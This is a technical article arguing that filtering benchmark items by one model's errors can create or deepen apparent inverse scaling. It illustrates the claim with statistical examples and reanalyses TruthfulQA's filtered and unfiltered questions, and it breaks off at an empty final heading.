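# Adversarial Filtering Against Specific Models as a Source of Spurious Inverse Scaling

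## Scaling trends, filtered test sets and the winner's curse

Inverse scaling is a pattern in which language models do worse on a task as their size or training compute (the amount of calculation used to train them) increases. It attracts attention because larger models beat smaller ones on most tests. Since 2021, researchers have assembled a fair number of tests that show inverse scaling. For several of these, the builders looked at how models answered before deciding which questions, or which whole tasks, to keep. This kind of selection can make scores fall with model size even if the models themselves don't get worse.

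### Scores plotted against scale

A language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large collection of text. Developers often train a model family, which is a set of models made with roughly the same recipe at different sizes. Size means the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The largest member of OpenAI's GPT-3 family, from 2020, has 175 billion. To draw a scaling trend, an evaluator gives every model in a family the same questions, called items, and plots the scores with parameters or training compute on the horizontal axis. This axis is usually logarithmic, so each step along it is a tenfold increase, and the part of it that the models cover is called the sampled range.

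In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023) plotted results against training compute rather than parameter count because compute tracks performance better. Their models used from about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). They also warn against comparing different model families by compute, since families differ in how much text they use per parameter. Trends within one family are safer to interpret.

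A family of three models, with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters, shows ordinary scaling if its members score 45%, 60% and 75% on a test. Scores of 60%, 50% and 40% would be inverse scaling, and scores of 60%, 40% and 70% would be U-shaped scaling, where performance falls and then rises as models grow. (The mirror image, such as 40%, 70% and 50%, also occurs and is called inverted-U scaling.) An evaluator who had only the two smaller models from the U-shaped family would have reported inverse scaling, with a steeper decline than in the family where it was genuine. This has happened in practice. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (Wei, Kim and Tay, 2022) took eleven tasks that appeared to show inverse scaling on models of up to 280 billion parameters, tested them on models of up to 540 billion, and classed six as U-shaped.

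### What a decline would mean

A model usually scores poorly on a test because it has not learned enough yet. According to scaling laws, a model's loss, its average error at predicting text, falls along a predictable curve as parameters, data and compute increase. More scale should therefore fix failures that come from poor prediction.

A score that falls with scale does not fit this account. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) explains why by separating two sources of false answers. When asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812, about a tenth of the right answer, because it had failed to learn multiplication from its training text. A model that fits the text better should make fewer mistakes of this kind. Other false answers are common in the text itself, such as the superstition that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Lin and colleagues call these imitative falsehoods,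 which should become more frequent as models fit the text better. McKenzie and colleagues extend this idea beyond truthfulness. They define inverse scaling as performance getting worse while training loss gets better, and they hypothesize that text prediction actively trains models into unwanted behaviour on many tasks.

A real decline points to a fault in the training objective, which will persist in larger models trained toward the same objective unless something else intervenes. That is a strong claim about systems nobody has built yet. If the decline is spurious, a forecaster who extends the line will underestimate the next generation's reliability, and a developer may work on changing the objective when more compute would have been enough. But *Emergent inabilities?* (2023) warns that a model family that does well at small scale may suddenly do worse as it grows, even on well-established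 tests, so it is not safe to dismiss every decline as a measurement artifact.

### Why builders filter their tests

Tests become less useful as models improve. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, describe models passing human baselines on standard collections such as SuperGLUE, which left little room to measure further progress. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, count a test as saturated when its top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the best any model has reached. Nearly half of the 60 language-model tests they studied were saturated, and older tests were more likely to be. A builder who wants a test to last therefore has good reason to leave out items that current models already get right.

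The other reason is that test questions can contain shortcuts. The people who write them leave stylistic traces, which a model can use without understanding the questions. If crowd workers tend to write wrong answers that are shorter than right ones, for example, a program that looks only at length will score well. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced adversarial filtering in *SWAG* to remove such shortcuts. The task in their test is to choose which of four endings follows the start of a scene, such as a woman taking a seat at the piano. For each scene, they had a language model write 1,023 wrong endings. They then repeatedly trained a classifier on part of the data, ran it on the rest, and replaced wrong endings that it spotted easily with ones that fooled it. The classifier's accuracy dropped from about 60% to near chance. Humans still got 88% of the finished items right, while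 models at the time stayed under 60%.

Adversarial filtering now broadly means building a test set by removing items, or replacing answer options, that a chosen model handles correctly. That model is called the filter model, and the item pool is everything the builders wrote or collected before filtering. A held-out model is one the builders did not use for filtering.

Removing items is the blunter method, and it can eliminate most of a test. *KMMMU* (2026), a test of Korean exam questions that include images, started with a pool of 68,214 questions. It ran four models over the pool in sequence and removed every question that any of them answered correctly, which left 3,466, about 5%. Each filter model therefore scores exactly zero on the final test, as measured in the filtering run. Because the procedure guarantees that score, it reveals almost nothing about how much Korean exam material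 the four models know, and a chart comparing them with a newer model would show a jump partly caused by the filter.

Some benchmark builders take precautions when they filter. *OfficeQA Pro* (2026), a test of reasoning over large document collections, dropped the questions that two strong AI agents both answered correctly, which cut it from 246 questions to 133. It kept the dropped questions in a fuller version, so anyone can compare results with and without the filter. For one part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a factuality test, the builders kept only questions that a set of openly downloadable models all got wrong. They chose those models to keep the selection separate from the commercial models they meant to evaluate. This guards against aiming the test at one of the evaluated models, but gives less protection if those models share weaknesses with the ones used for filtering.

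The concern behind these precautions goes back at least to Phang and colleagues, who caution that a test targeting a specific model may be unduly hard for one class of models and not for others. This is usually a concern about fairness between competing models, but it can also affect scaling trends when the disadvantaged class is large models.

### Regression to the mean and the winner's curse

Regression to the mean occurs when something is selected for an extreme measurement and a second measurement tends to be less extreme. A simple exam example shows how this works.

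Suppose 900 students sit an exam. A third of them have a true level of 50 marks, a third of 60 and a third of 70, so the average is 60. On the day, luck takes away 10 marks, does nothing, or adds 10, with equal chances. The school picks out everyone who scored 50 or less:

| True level | Luck on the day | First score | Students picked | Expected score on a retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −10 | 40 | 100 | 50 |
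| 50 | 0 | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| 60 | −10 | 50 | 100 | 60 |

These 300 students averaged 46.7 on the first exam. On a retest, where their luck is independent of their luck the first time, they will average about 53.3 without any teaching in between. They are weaker than their classmates by 6.7 marks, but the gap on the first exam was 13.3, twice the true figure, because a cut-off on scores selects for both weakness and bad luck.

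It is easy to mistakenly attribute the recovery to some cause. *Regression toward the mean*, a paper on detecting the phenomenon in medical data, gives the example of rehabilitation programmes, where evaluators who overlook it attribute a patient's improvement to the treatment. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) stress in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists still regularly invent causes for such patterns.

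They also treat the winner's curse as one instance of it. Their example is the oil company ARCO, which bid for drilling rights at government auctions based on its experts' estimates. When ARCO won, it usually found less oil than the experts had predicted, because the winning bid tends to come from the firm that overestimated the most. The problem gets worse with more bidders. In research, the winner's curse is the overestimate that results when somebody reports an effect because its measured value was the largest or passed a threshold.

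van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, worked out how bad the overestimate gets. They take a measurement that is right on average, with normally distributed error, and ask what happens if only results beyond some threshold count. The survivors always overstate the size of the effect on average. The overstatement grows with the measurement error and with the strictness of the threshold, and it shrinks as the true effect gets larger. With the usual threshold of 1.96 standard errors, their formula implies that an effect whose true size is one standard error will look about two and a half times too big among the results that pass. An effect of three standard errors will look only about 9% too big.

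Suppose the largest model in a family truly scores 3 points lower than the smallest on each of many tasks, and each comparison has a standard error of 3 points, roughly the sampling error for two models near 50% on 550 items. If only statistically significant drops are published, the average published drop will be about 7.5 points, far more than the true 3, even though each result is an honest measurement.

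van Zwet and Cator's remedy is shrinkage. Multiply the measured effect by τ²/(τ² + se²), where τ² is the variance of true effects across the field and se² the variance of the measurement error. In the exam, true levels and luck vary by equal amounts, so the factor is one half, and half of 13.3 is the true gap of 6.7. The difficulty with real test sets is that nobody knows τ² very well, least of all when the tasks that failed to show anything interesting never left somebody's hard drive.

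In adversarial filtering, the filter model's peculiarities, such as odd gaps in its knowledge and phrasings that lead it to wrong answers, play the role that luck plays in the exam analogy. Unlike a student's bad luck, they persist on a retest, because a model set to give its single most likely answer makes the same mistakes every time. They don't fully carry over to a held-out model of equal ability, so the regression to the mean appears in the held-out model's score. Phang and colleagues found the corresponding effect, with much worse scores for models that shared a pretrained base with the filter.

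### Two ways for selection to bend a trend

The suspicion about inverse scaling comes in two forms, and they call for different evidence.

Selecting test items by a single model's errors can tilt a scaling curve downward. A builder writes a pool of items, runs a large model on them and discards those it gets right. This lowers the large model's score by design. It lowers smaller models' scores by less, as long as they succeed on somewhat different items. In TruthfulQA, the leading case, Lin and colleagues discarded questions that GPT-3-175B, the largest model of its family, consistently answered correctly. They listed this filtering as a rival explanation of their result.

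The other form comes from selecting whole tasks because their scores fell, and it can occur without anyone filtering individual items. People propose many tasks, someone measures the trend on each, and the tasks with falling trends get the attention, so the measured slopes are subject to the winner's curse. The Inverse Scaling Prize contest chose the eleven tasks above this way from 99 submissions, though McKenzie and colleagues also checked the trends on held-out model families.

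An inverse scaling result can be partly real and partly an effect of selection. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 problems, out of 1,485 from five existing tests, on which models with up to 10 billion parameters outperform models with 70 billion or more by an average of 28.4 points. If the same answers were used to pick the problems and to measure the gap, selection accounts for some of the gap, because a pool of 1,485 will contain problems on which the small models merely got lucky. Testing the same 115 problems on models that weren't used to select them would show how much.

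A selection artifact is a trend, or part of one, that comes from how somebody chose the items or tasks rather than from how models change with scale. Selection may create a decline where scores on the whole item pool would have been flat or rising. It may deepen a real decline, as the cut-off in the exam doubled a real gap, or it may do neither. For example, SWAG was filtered with small, style-based classifiers unrelated to the large language models that might later be tested on it, and there is no obvious reason for such a filter to lower the largest model's score the most. And if scores on a task drop from 95% to 5% across a family, over hundreds of items and in families that nobody consulted when choosing the task, measurement luck can explain very little of the drop.

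## How filtering on one model's errors can turn a rising trend into a falling one

How much a filter lowers the scores of the filter model and the other models depends on which items in the pool each model answers correctly. A few lines of algebra are enough to calculate these drops.

### Each item has its own chance of success

Many models sample their answers, picking each token at random according to computed probabilities, so they may get a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Two copies of a model trained from different random starting points also disagree on some questions. Each item therefore has a probability p that the model answers it correctly in one try, or draw. The average of p over the whole pool, written μ, is the expected score on the unfiltered test.

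In *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?*, Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) estimated how likely BERT, an early language model, was to answer each item correctly, which they called instance accuracy. For each of five model sizes, they pretrained 10 copies with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy (trained it further on the task) 5 times, giving 50 answers per item. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, models of a given size were always right or always wrong on most items, but were right only some of the time on a sizable fraction. Two mid-sized copies that differed only in their fine-tuning seed disagreed on about 8% of items, although their overall accuracies were within 0.1 points of each other. Because a filter works on single answers, this noise affects it far more than it affects an overall score.

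### Scores on the items that survive

Suppose a builder runs a model L once on every item and keeps the ones it gets wrong. An item survives with probability 1 − p_L, so the surviving share of the pool is 1 − μ_L on average. An evaluator then tests L on the survivors with fresh draws. To score on an item now, L must have failed it the first time and pass it the second, so its expected score is:

mean of p_L(1 − p_L) ÷ (1 − μ_L) = μ_L − Var(p_L)/(1 − μ_L)

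Var(p_L) is the variance of L's chances, a measure of how much they differ from item to item. The equality holds because the mean of p_L² is μ_L² + Var(p_L). For any other model S, if its draws are independent of L's once the item is fixed, the same steps give:

mean of p_S(1 − p_L) ÷ (1 − μ_L) = μ_S − Cov(p_S, p_L)/(1 − μ_L)

The covariance, Cov(p_S, p_L), is positive when S tends to do better on the items where L does better. Filtering therefore lowers L's score because L's accuracy varies across items, but it lowers S's score only to the extent that S's accuracy varies with L's.

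If L had the same chance of answering every item correctly, its variance would be zero, the filter would remove items at random, and L would score μ_L again on a fresh run. If L always gives the same answer to the same question, every p is 0 or 1, the variance reaches its maximum of μ_L(1 − μ_L), and L scores zero on every rerun. A small model that guesses at random among four options has p = 0.25 on every item, so its covariance with L is zero and it still scores 25% whichever items the builder removes. On a multiple-choice test, the smallest models may therefore stay at chance while the filter model falls below it.

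The independence assumption can fail, for example, when an evaluator gives both models the same randomly chosen worked examples. An unlucky choice may cause both models to make errors together, and S will then lose more than the formula predicts.

Setting the second score above the first gives the condition for S to overtake L:

Var(p_L) − Cov(p_S, p_L) > (μ_L − μ_S)(1 − μ_L)

The right-hand side is L's lead over S on the full pool, multiplied by the share of items that survive. Both factors can be small. If L scores 90% and leads by 5 points, their product is only 0.005, and a modest mismatch between the two models' strengths will exceed it.

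However, with fresh draws, S can't score higher than L unless L is truly worse than S on at least some items. The filter only changes the mix of items, and a model that is at least as likely as another to answer each item correctly will score at least as high on any mix.

Zhong and colleagues looked for items that a smaller model gets right and a larger one gets wrong. When they compared single copies of the two largest BERT sizes, 4.5% of items fit this description, but after allowing for noise they could confirm only about 1.2% of items. Between the smallest and largest sizes they could confirm about 4%, while overall accuracy rose by 10 points. Some of these items had wrong or debatable labels, but others were labeled correctly.

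Dropping the items a large model gets right concentrates those on which larger models do worse than smaller ones, so even a 4% share of them can matter. On 0.9% of the MNLI items, the smallest model Zhong and colleagues trained was nearly always right and the largest nearly always wrong. If a large model scored 85% on a pool with the same share of such items, dropping everything it got right would raise their share to about 6%.

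### Three models and a false U

In this invented example, a test builder starts with a pool of 1,000 items, half of them easy and half hard. S is a small model, L is the largest model available at the time, and X is a still larger model that comes out later. The builder filters on L's errors.

| | S | L | X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance on an easy item | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chance on a hard item | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
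| Score on the whole pool | 45% | 60% | 80% |
| Items L got wrong in one draw, fresh answers | 41.25% | 37.5% | 68.75% |
| The same items, L's original answers reused | 41.25% | 0% | 68.75% |
| Pool without items L got right five times in five, fresh answers | 42.9% | 47.5% | 73.7% |

L fails about 50 of the 500 easy items and 350 of the 500 hard ones, so the filter keeps 400 items in expectation, and seven out of eight are hard. L's chance of answering correctly is 0.3 above its average on easy items and 0.3 below it on hard ones, so the variance of that chance is 0.09. Its covariance with S's chance is 0.015. S overtakes L after filtering if the variance minus the covariance is larger than L's original lead times the share of items that survive. The difference is 0.075 and the product is 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.06, so S overtakes L.

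Anyone who tests S and L on the finished set will see a drop of 3.75 points where the pool shows a gain of 15. When X arrives, the curve turns into a U. (With only 400 items the drop is about one standard error, so a real builder would need a larger pool to be confident of it.)

Each larger model does better on the full pool, so the U misdescribes it. The U does accurately describe the hard items, on which L really is weaker than S. These were a minority of the pool, but filtering made them most of the test. If the evaluator also reuses the answers that L gave during filtering, accuracy drops to zero at L and rises again beyond it, even if no item is truly harder for L than for S.

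X's recovery is an assumption of the example and doesn't follow from the algebra. Zhong and colleagues found that items that improved between the smallest and middle model sizes tended to improve again between the middle and largest. If declines continue in the same way, X will do even worse than L on some of the items where L does worse than S, and the curve will not turn up on those items.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, shows how quickly later models can exceed the difficulty range a benchmark was filtered for. Its builders selected part of the test for difficulty using the answers of seven openly downloadable models, frozen in August 2026. The leaderboard has since grown to 108 models, and the best are already above that range. A curve drawn in August would have left out models that appeared within weeks, though this does not establish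 that the selection changed any trend.

### Removing only what the model always gets right

A less strict filter removes an item only if L answers it correctly several times in a row. With five draws, it removes an item with probability p_L⁵, which is 0.59 for an easy item in the example and about 0.002 for a hard one. It keeps about 704 items, 29% of them easy. The scores are 42.9%, 47.5% and 73.7%, as in the last row of the table. The 15-point rise from S to L shrinks to less than 5 points, but L still scores higher.

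The general formula barely changes. Each model's score falls by Cov(p, p_L⁵)/(1 − mean of p_L⁵), where p is that model's chance of answering each item correctly. More draws weaken the filter further, since L will answer fewer items correctly on every draw. Reusing old answers also distorts the results less, because L would score about 43.1% on its original draws instead of zero, roughly level with S.

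TruthfulQA's filter was of this milder kind, since Lin and colleagues drew several random samples before discarding a question. *AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming test, also used one. It had DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which it describes as moderately capable, attempt each problem ten times and discarded those the model solved every time, which were 25.1% of the Python problems.

The effect of a rule like this depends mostly on how many items it removes. On OpenTWBench, removing the items that all the models answered correctly changed the top scores by only 0.6 to 3.0%, because there were few such items. The OpenTWBench paper concludes that writing harder items or selecting harder subsets lowers scores, while deleting easy items does little. That holds for its pool, but deleting easy items would change scores much more in a pool where the filter model answers a third of the items correctly.

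### Chance errors, peculiar weaknesses and shared difficulty

L can fail an item because of bad luck on one draw, because of a lasting weakness that other models don't have, or because the item is hard for everyone. A filter collects all three kinds of failure, and each kind affects a scaling curve differently.

Chance errors disappear when somebody runs L again. In the example, L loses all 60 of its points when its old answers are reused, but recovers 37.5 of them with fresh draws. *Beat the AI* (Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) measured this recovery on real models. Crowd workers wrote reading-comprehension questions while a model tried to answer them, and the builders kept only the questions it got wrong. They did this separately with BiDAF, an older and weaker design, with BERT, and with RoBERTa, a better-trained relative of BERT. Each model scored exactly zero on the questions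 written against it.

The builders then retrained each model on the same data, changing only the random seed and the order of the training examples. On the test portions, the new copies matched the correct answer exactly on 11.6% (BiDAF), 18.9% (BERT) and 16.1% (RoBERTa) of the questions, between a fifth and a quarter of what the same designs score on SQuAD, the ordinary dataset they were trained on. The original score of zero therefore overstated the weakness, but most of the drop from SQuAD was not due to chance. Part of it came from the writers deliberately making the questions harder, which a filter on a fixed pool of questions would not do.

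The share of chance errors also depends on the kind of mistake. *CausalDS* (2026) tests AI agents on causal questions in data science, and runs the whole test three times. When an agent failed a task through a data science error in at least one run, it failed that way in all three runs 51.9% of the time. The figure was 35.6% for reasoning errors and 8.3% for trouble with tools or running code. A builder who filters on a single run of an agent will therefore keep many tasks that the agent failed because a tool broke, and the agent will pass most of those next time.

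Running the model again gives a fresh draw if the model samples its answers. If it always gives its most likely answer, only a retrained copy would show which of its errors came from randomness in training. Nobody is likely to make that copy for a commercial model that cost millions to train.

Lasting weaknesses specific to L still lower its score when it is rerun. Suppose L's average chance of answering correctly stays the same on easy items and on hard items, but varies more within each group. L now has a 100% chance on half of the easy items and 80% on the other half, and a 60% chance on half of the hard items and 0% on the other half. It still scores 60% on the pool. On the items that survive a one-draw filter, it scores 25% with fresh draws, down from 37.5%, while S and X stay at 41.25% and 68.75% because L's new weak spots don't affect their chances. The dip is 12.5 points deeper, even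 though all three models score the same on the pool as before.

*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) offers a real case of a weaker model overtaking a stronger one. Crowd workers wrote sentences to make a model misjudge whether each one followed from a passage, contradicted it, or did neither. In the second round, they wrote against a set of RoBERTa models trained with different random seeds. One model was picked at random each turn so that writers couldn't rely on the quirks of a single copy. The RoBERTa models still scored only 19.3% on the finished round, well below the 33% expected from guessing. Nie and colleagues concluded that the writers had found weaknesses common to that class of model.

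BERT scored 32.6% on the same round, overtaking RoBERTa as the condition describes, although it trails RoBERTa on MNLI by 86.3% to 90.9%. That score is about what random guessing among three labels would get, so BERT showed no ability on these items. It moved ahead because it had not learned whatever led RoBERTa to the wrong label. The two models are similar in design but are not a small and a large member of one family, so the result shows that the mechanism works but not how often it affects a scaling curve.

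Shared difficulty lowers every model's score. S lost 3.75 points in the example and X lost 11.25, and Phang and colleagues also saw all scores fall when they filtered with stronger models. A fall in every model's score can still change the trend. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) notes that two models that nearly tie on a test full of easy questions may be far apart on one weighted toward hard ones. In the example, L loses more than its neighbours because its success rate drops most sharply between easy and hard items. A builder who had picked hard items by asking experts, with no model involved, would have got the same dip from the same mix of items. The dip is still a selection artifact, but the identity of the filter model did not cause it.

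### Where the filter model sits in the range

Take any filter model F and any other model M. On fresh draws, the filter changes M's lead over F by:

(Var(p_F) − Cov(p_M, p_F))/(1 − μ_F)

When this is positive, F's score drops relative to other models' scores. If F is the largest model on the chart, the right end of the curve drops, and the trend flattens or reverses. If F is the smallest, the left end drops, and the rise looks steeper than it is. If F is in the middle, the curve dips there. The table shows the scores of S, L and X, in that order, when a builder filters the example's pool on each model in turn, keeping only the items that model gets wrong in one draw.

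| Filter model | Fresh answers | Filter model's old answers reused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45, 60, 80% | – |
| S | 44.5, 57.3, 78.6% | 0, 57.3, 78.6% |
| L | 41.25, 37.5, 68.75% | 41.25, 0, 68.75% |
| X | 41.25, 37.5, 68.75% | 41.25, 37.5, 0% |

When answers are reused, filtering on S produces a very large rise in scores. Filtering on X produces a steady fall, even though scores nearly double in the unfiltered pool.

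With fresh answers, the rows for L and X are identical because both filters happen to leave one easy item for every seven hard ones, and only that mix matters here. Filtering on S slightly narrows the gap between S and L, from 15 points to 12.7, because S has almost the same chance on every item (a variance of 0.0025 against a covariance of 0.015), which makes the formula negative. The rule about position therefore doesn't always hold for fresh answers. It does hold whenever F's chances vary from item to item at least as much as M's, unless the two models' chances are perfectly correlated.

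Lasting weaknesses specific to the filter model usually satisfy the condition. Suppose S has a chance of 0.9 on half of the easy items and 0.1 on the rest, and 0.8 on half of the hard items and zero on the rest. Its average is still 45%. Filtering on this S gives scores of 15.5% for S, 57.3% for L and 78.6% for X with fresh draws, so the gap between S and L grows from 15 points to nearly 42. Suppose instead that S is as it was originally and X is uneven, with chances of 1 and 0.9 on the two halves of the easy items and 1 and 0.3 on the two halves of the hard items. Filtering on X then gives 41.25% for S and 37.5% for both L and X. Scores that rise from 45% to 80% on the full pool now fall from S to L and stay flat from L to X, even though no old answers are reused.

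The reading-comprehension questions show both distortions when tested on retrained copies of the models. BERT beat BiDAF by 18 points on ordinary SQuAD questions and by about 35 on questions written against BiDAF, the weaker of the two. RoBERTa's lead over BiDAF shrank from 16.5 points on SQuAD to 7.8 on questions written against RoBERTa. RoBERTa stayed ahead, but both models scored so low on that set (16.1% and 8.3%) that there was little room for a large gap. *Beat the AI* used new questions for each opponent, so these figures also reflect any differences in how the questions were written.

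Benchmark builders mostly filter against the most capable models, as in *APEX-Accounting* (2026). Frontier models scored high on its original 599 candidate tasks, so the builders used Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to find the hardest groups of tasks, called worlds. They ranked the worlds by the three models' average scores on the 16 hardest tasks in each, and built the test from the ten lowest-scoring worlds. Averaging over three models and many tasks reduces the influence of chance errors and of any one model's weaknesses, though weaknesses shared by all three would still affect the selection.

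The filter model's position in the range of tested models changes as new models appear, and the apparent trend changes with it. When the test was built, L was at the top of the range, and an evaluator would have reported inverse scaling. Once X exists, L is in the middle, and an evaluator would report U-shaped scaling. A few years later, when few people run models as small as S, L may be the weakest model still plotted, and the same 400 items will appear to show unusually fast progress.

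## TruthfulQA: filtered and unfiltered questions compared

Only about half of TruthfulQA's questions went through a filter, so we can check how much of its downward trend the filter caused. Lin and colleagues wrote all 817 questions themselves, in 38 categories such as health, law and conspiracies, to target false beliefs that some people hold. Typical questions are about what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, or whether coughing can stop a heart attack.

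### Two batches of questions

For the first batch, the researchers discarded the questions that GPT-3-175B answered correctly in repeated random samples, which left 437 filtered questions. They then used what they had learned about the model's errors to write 380 more questions that they expected some humans and models to answer falsely. They call these unfiltered because they didn't test them on the model before including them. The paper doesn't report how many questions were discarded, so we can't calculate how far the filter should have lowered the model's score.

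The filter used GPT-3-175B in one setup. Lin and colleagues placed a short passage, or prompt, before each question to get the model to answer in the right format. Their default, the QA prompt, is a handful of trivia questions with answers. One asks for the square root of banana, and the answer is "I have no comment."

They then tested four sizes of GPT-3 and four of GPT-Neo/J, a family of downloadable models similar to GPT-3 but trained on different text. They also tested two sizes of GPT-2, GPT-3's predecessor, and four sizes of UnifiedQA, which has a different design and extra training on question answering. Each model gave its most likely answer to every question. The authors graded the answers without knowing which model had produced them, using 13 labels, each with a score they had set beforehand. For example, a mostly true answer gets 0.9, a mixture of true and false gets 0.1, and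 a false answer gets 0. A model's truth score is its average over the questions. The headline percentages count an answer as true if it scores at least 0.5.

The share of true answers fell from about 37% for the smallest GPT-3 model to 20% for the largest, and from 44% to 27% between the smallest and largest GPT-Neo/J models. A human participant answered 94% of the questions truthfully. Lin and colleagues believed imitative falsehoods were a substantial cause of the false answers, but they thought some questions probably exploited other weaknesses of larger models instead, given how they had built the test.

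### GPT-3 on each batch

The paper lists truth scores for all 817 questions and for the 380 unfiltered ones. The overall score is an average of the filtered and unfiltered scores, weighted by the number of questions, so the filtered score is:

(817 × overall score − 380 × unfiltered score) ÷ 437

For GPT-3-175B, this gives (817 × 0.209 − 380 × 0.284) ÷ 437, or about 0.144.

| GPT-3 model | All questions | Unfiltered | Filtered (derived) | Unfiltered minus filtered |
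|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350M | 0.330 | 0.378 | 0.288 | 0.090 |
| 1.3B | 0.309 | 0.316 | 0.303 | 0.013 |
| 6.7B | 0.236 | 0.258 | 0.217 | 0.041 |
| 175B | 0.209 | 0.284 | 0.144 | 0.140 |

Rounding in the published scores can move the derived ones by about 0.001. (An earlier version of the paper labelled the three smaller models 2.7B, 6.7B and 13B, with almost identical scores. The order of the models is the same either way.)

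The overall score drops by 0.027 between 6.7B and 175B, and the whole drop comes from the filtered questions. The score on those questions falls by a third, from 0.217 to 0.144, while the score on the unfiltered questions rises by 0.026. A filter that targets the largest model should produce this pattern.

The rise on the unfiltered questions could easily be due to chance, however. Since every answer scores between 0 and 1, the standard error of an average score m over n questions is at most √(m(1 − m)/n). This limit is about 0.022 for the 6.7B model and 0.023 for the 175B model, so the difference between their scores has a standard error of up to 0.032. The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because both models answered the same questions and tend to succeed on the same ones. If their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 0.023. The rise of 0.026 is therefore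 roughly one standard error, too little to show that GPT-3 would have improved at the last step without the filter.

The fall of 0.073 on the filtered questions is harder to attribute to chance, since its standard error is at most 0.026. The gap between that fall and the rise of 0.026 on the unfiltered questions is about 2.4 standard errors, which is also more than chance would usually produce.

Before the last increase in model size, from 350M to 6.7B, the score falls more on the unfiltered questions (by 0.120, about 3.6 standard errors) than on the filtered ones (by 0.071). More than three quarters of GPT-3's overall decline had already happened by 6.7B, among models whose answers were not used in the filtering.

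### The same model with other prompts

Lin and colleagues also ran GPT-3-175B with no prompt and with four other prompts. The chat prompt imitates a message exchange, and the long-form prompt imitates a blog post. The helpful prompt describes a professor who avoids common myths and declines to comment unless certain, while the harmful prompt contains sample answers from a conspiracy theorist. The same subtraction gives filtered scores for all five setups.

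| Prompt for GPT-3-175B | Unfiltered | Filtered (derived) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| QA (used for filtering) | 0.284 | 0.144 | 0.140 |
| None | 0.315 | 0.240 | 0.075 |
| Harmful | 0.157 | 0.095 | 0.062 |
| Long-form | 0.380 | 0.326 | 0.054 |
| Chat | 0.493 | 0.443 | 0.050 |
| Helpful | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.017 |

The difference between filtered and unfiltered questions is nearly twice as large with the QA prompt as with any other. If the filter had only collected questions that the model gets wrong whatever the prompt, the difference should be about the same with every prompt. A good part of the model's deficit on filtered questions therefore seems to come from the exact setup that the authors used for filtering.

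The chat and helpful prompts weaken the comparison because they lead the model to give many evasive answers, which count as true on almost any question and so shrink the difference. Running without a prompt avoids most of this problem, since 94% of those answers are informative, but the difference between 0.140 and 0.075 is only about one and a half standard errors. The harmful prompt's scores are so low that a large difference is hardly possible, but its filtered score is still 39% lower than its unfiltered score, not far from the QA prompt's 49% drop.

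There are two simple ways to estimate how much of GPT-3's decline the filter caused. From 350M to 175B, the overall score falls by 0.121 and the score on the unfiltered questions falls by 0.094. If an unfiltered test would have shown the smaller decline, the filter accounts for a little over a fifth of the overall decline. The second estimate assumes that GPT-3-175B should have scored only 0.025 lower on the filtered questions than on the unfiltered ones, which was the average difference for the other thirteen models. It would then have scored about 0.271 overall, and the filter would account for about half of the decline. Neither estimate is precise, since the standard error of the unfiltered decline alone is about 0.034.

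### GPT-Neo/J and shared weaknesses

The filtering did not use GPT-Neo/J, but its score still falls between the smallest model (125 million parameters) and the largest (6 billion). It drops from 0.384 to 0.287 on unfiltered questions and from about 0.386 to 0.238 on filtered questions.

The fall of 0.097 on the unfiltered questions is almost the same as GPT-3's and nearly three standard errors. It is the best evidence in TruthfulQA that the filter didn't create the whole decline, because Lin and colleagues hadn't tried these questions on any model and never filtered with this model family. But the fall depends heavily on the 6B model. The unfiltered scores are nearly flat across the three smaller sizes, at 0.384, 0.382 and 0.370, then drop to 0.287 at 6B. The 6B model is GPT-J, a separate release that Lin and colleagues group with the GPT-Neo models, so a difference other than size could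 have contributed to the drop.

The score falls by 0.148 on the filtered questions, about 50% more than on the unfiltered ones. The filter could explain the difference, because it lowers GPT-J's score to the extent that GPT-J fails on the same questions as GPT-3-175B. The 125M model is much weaker and often doesn't give a relevant answer, so its failures probably overlap less with GPT-3-175B's. If so, the filter will lower the right end of the GPT-Neo/J curve more than the left end.

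The scores of the smallest and largest models fit this account. The 125M model does equally well on both batches, while GPT-J does worse on the filtered one by about 0.05. The models in between fit less well, since the 1.3B model does worse on the filtered batch by about 0.06 and the 2.7B model does slightly better. Each of these differences has a standard error of about 0.03, and the trend is steeper on filtered questions by only about one standard error.

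There is direct evidence that the models' failures overlap. Lin and colleagues counted how many of the four largest models, one from each family, answered each question truthfully. If the models had failed independently at their observed rates, all four would have been wrong on about 19% of the questions and all four right on fewer than 1%. The actual figures were 26.2% and 4.2%. This overlap is moderate, and some of it may arise only because certain questions are hard for every model.

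It also doesn't show why the models fail together. Lin and colleagues argue that imitative falsehoods would carry over from GPT-3 to GPT-J, which has similar training text and performance, and that other weaknesses would be less likely to. That difference in likelihood seems reasonable, but similar models can also share weaknesses that don't come from repeating popular errors, as the RoBERTa models in *Adversarial NLI* did. The GPT-Neo/J result is strong evidence against peculiarities of GPT-3-175B as the whole explanation, but weaker evidence against weaknesses common to large models of this kind.

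In the other two families, scores on unfiltered questions fall by 0.031 (GPT-2) and 0.048 (UnifiedQA), both within about 1.4 standard errors, and scores on filtered questions barely change. There is no sign that the filter produced a decline in either family.

### Matched controls and paraphrases

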